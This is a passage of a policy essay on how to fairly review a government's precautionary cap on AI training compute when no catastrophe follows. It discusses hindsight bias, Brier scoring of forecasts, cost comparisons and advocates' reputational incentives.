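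A quiet outcome should only slightly change what the official does next. Even if the control made no difference to the risk, the official's estimate of that risk should fall only to 4.8%. At that level, a control that did work would still be worth $20 billion. It would take fourteen independent quiet outcomes to bring the estimate below 2%, where even a fully effective control is no longer worth its price.

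A critic who says the advocate deserves less trust and a defender who says the government made the right choice can both be correct. They would disagree much less if they said whether they were judging the advocate or the decision.

### How to run a fair review

The government should schedule the review when it adopts the control. Baron and Hershey observe that we seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. If a review happens only when somebody is angry, the people who were harmed by a needless cap will get one, but people who wrongly dismissed a danger may escape review because they were lucky.

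The reviewers first need to find out what people knew at the time, using dated forecasts, test results and minutes of meetings. Asking witnesses is not enough, since Fischhoff's students could not set aside an ending they had already read. Sencer refused to put a number on the swine flu risk, so later investigators had no forecast of his to score. Reviewers can also list the reasons someone might have had to expect a catastrophe, a technique psychologists call "consider the opposite".

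Written records also protect against forecasters who remember their predictions as better than they were. In the LessWrong discussion of *Only fools avoid hindsight bias*, one commenter objects that people who adjust an old forecast after learning the result will almost always make it look more accurate than it was. The same applies to a critic who now remembers having been certain that nothing would happen.

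Next the reviewers should score the forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happens, a 10% warning scores 0.01 and a 90% warning scores 0.81. But someone who always says 0.1% will get a nearly perfect score every year until a catastrophe happens. The reviewers should therefore include many smaller predictions that could easily have gone either way, such as when a model would pass a certain test or whether one would break into another company's servers. They should score the critics' predictions in the same way.

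The reviewers should also check what a cap cost by comparing what each side predicted with what companies actually paid. Companies have reason to exaggerate their costs, and advocates have reason to leave out the useful things the forbidden models would have done.

Finally, they should ask whether cheaper protection was available. Kunreuther describes a New Jersey homeowner whose flood insurance costs $4,000 a year. Raising the house with a $25,000 loan would cut the premium to $520, and loan payments of $2,040 would bring the yearly total to $2,560. A homeowner who kept paying the full premium would be right to have insurance but would waste $1,440 a year. A government that capped training may similarly have been right to act but wrong to choose a cap, if a reporting duty with a trigger would have given most of the protection at a much lower cost. They should count only options that people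 could have identified at the time, such as making the swine flu vaccine in 1976 but waiting to use it.

### Whether anyone will judge this way

Most people will never read such a review, and telling them about outcome bias won't help much, since even people who reject the bias show it. Companies that paid for a cap would have little reason to accept a favourable verdict, and reporters may find a wasted billion easier to explain than a Brier score. Officials may come to feel they knew all along that nothing would happen. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that this overconfidence can make the past seem free of surprises and leave people unprepared for the future.

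Advocates therefore have to plan for how officials will actually react. If nothing happens after a warning of a 10% risk, a perfectly fair official would lose about three points of trust. But if real officials would go from acting on 60% of warnings to acting on 40%, the advocate should count the full 20-point drop when deciding whether to ask for the control. Most of that drop would probably be undeserved, but it would still make officials less likely to act on the next warning.

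Kunreuther proposes flood insurance policies that last several years, so that households can't cancel them after a short period without a flood. An early expiry date on a compute control has the opposite effect, because legislators must decide whether to renew the control just when it may look like a waste of money. Advocates who expect to be judged unfairly therefore have another reason to prefer scheduled reviews, though companies will reasonably want some protection against a bad rule that never ends.

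Advocates can go too far in planning for unfair judgment. If they keep quiet whenever critics might mock them, critics can block a warning without answering it, and the next person will find it even harder to speak up. Grace's complaint about shame is most persuasive here. An advocate who believes that a control is worth all its drawbacks, including undeserved damage to their reputation, should ask for it and accept some ridicule. A fair review may not change many minds in the first year, but an official who wants to act on a later warning could show the review to colleagues who remember only the harm the cap did.
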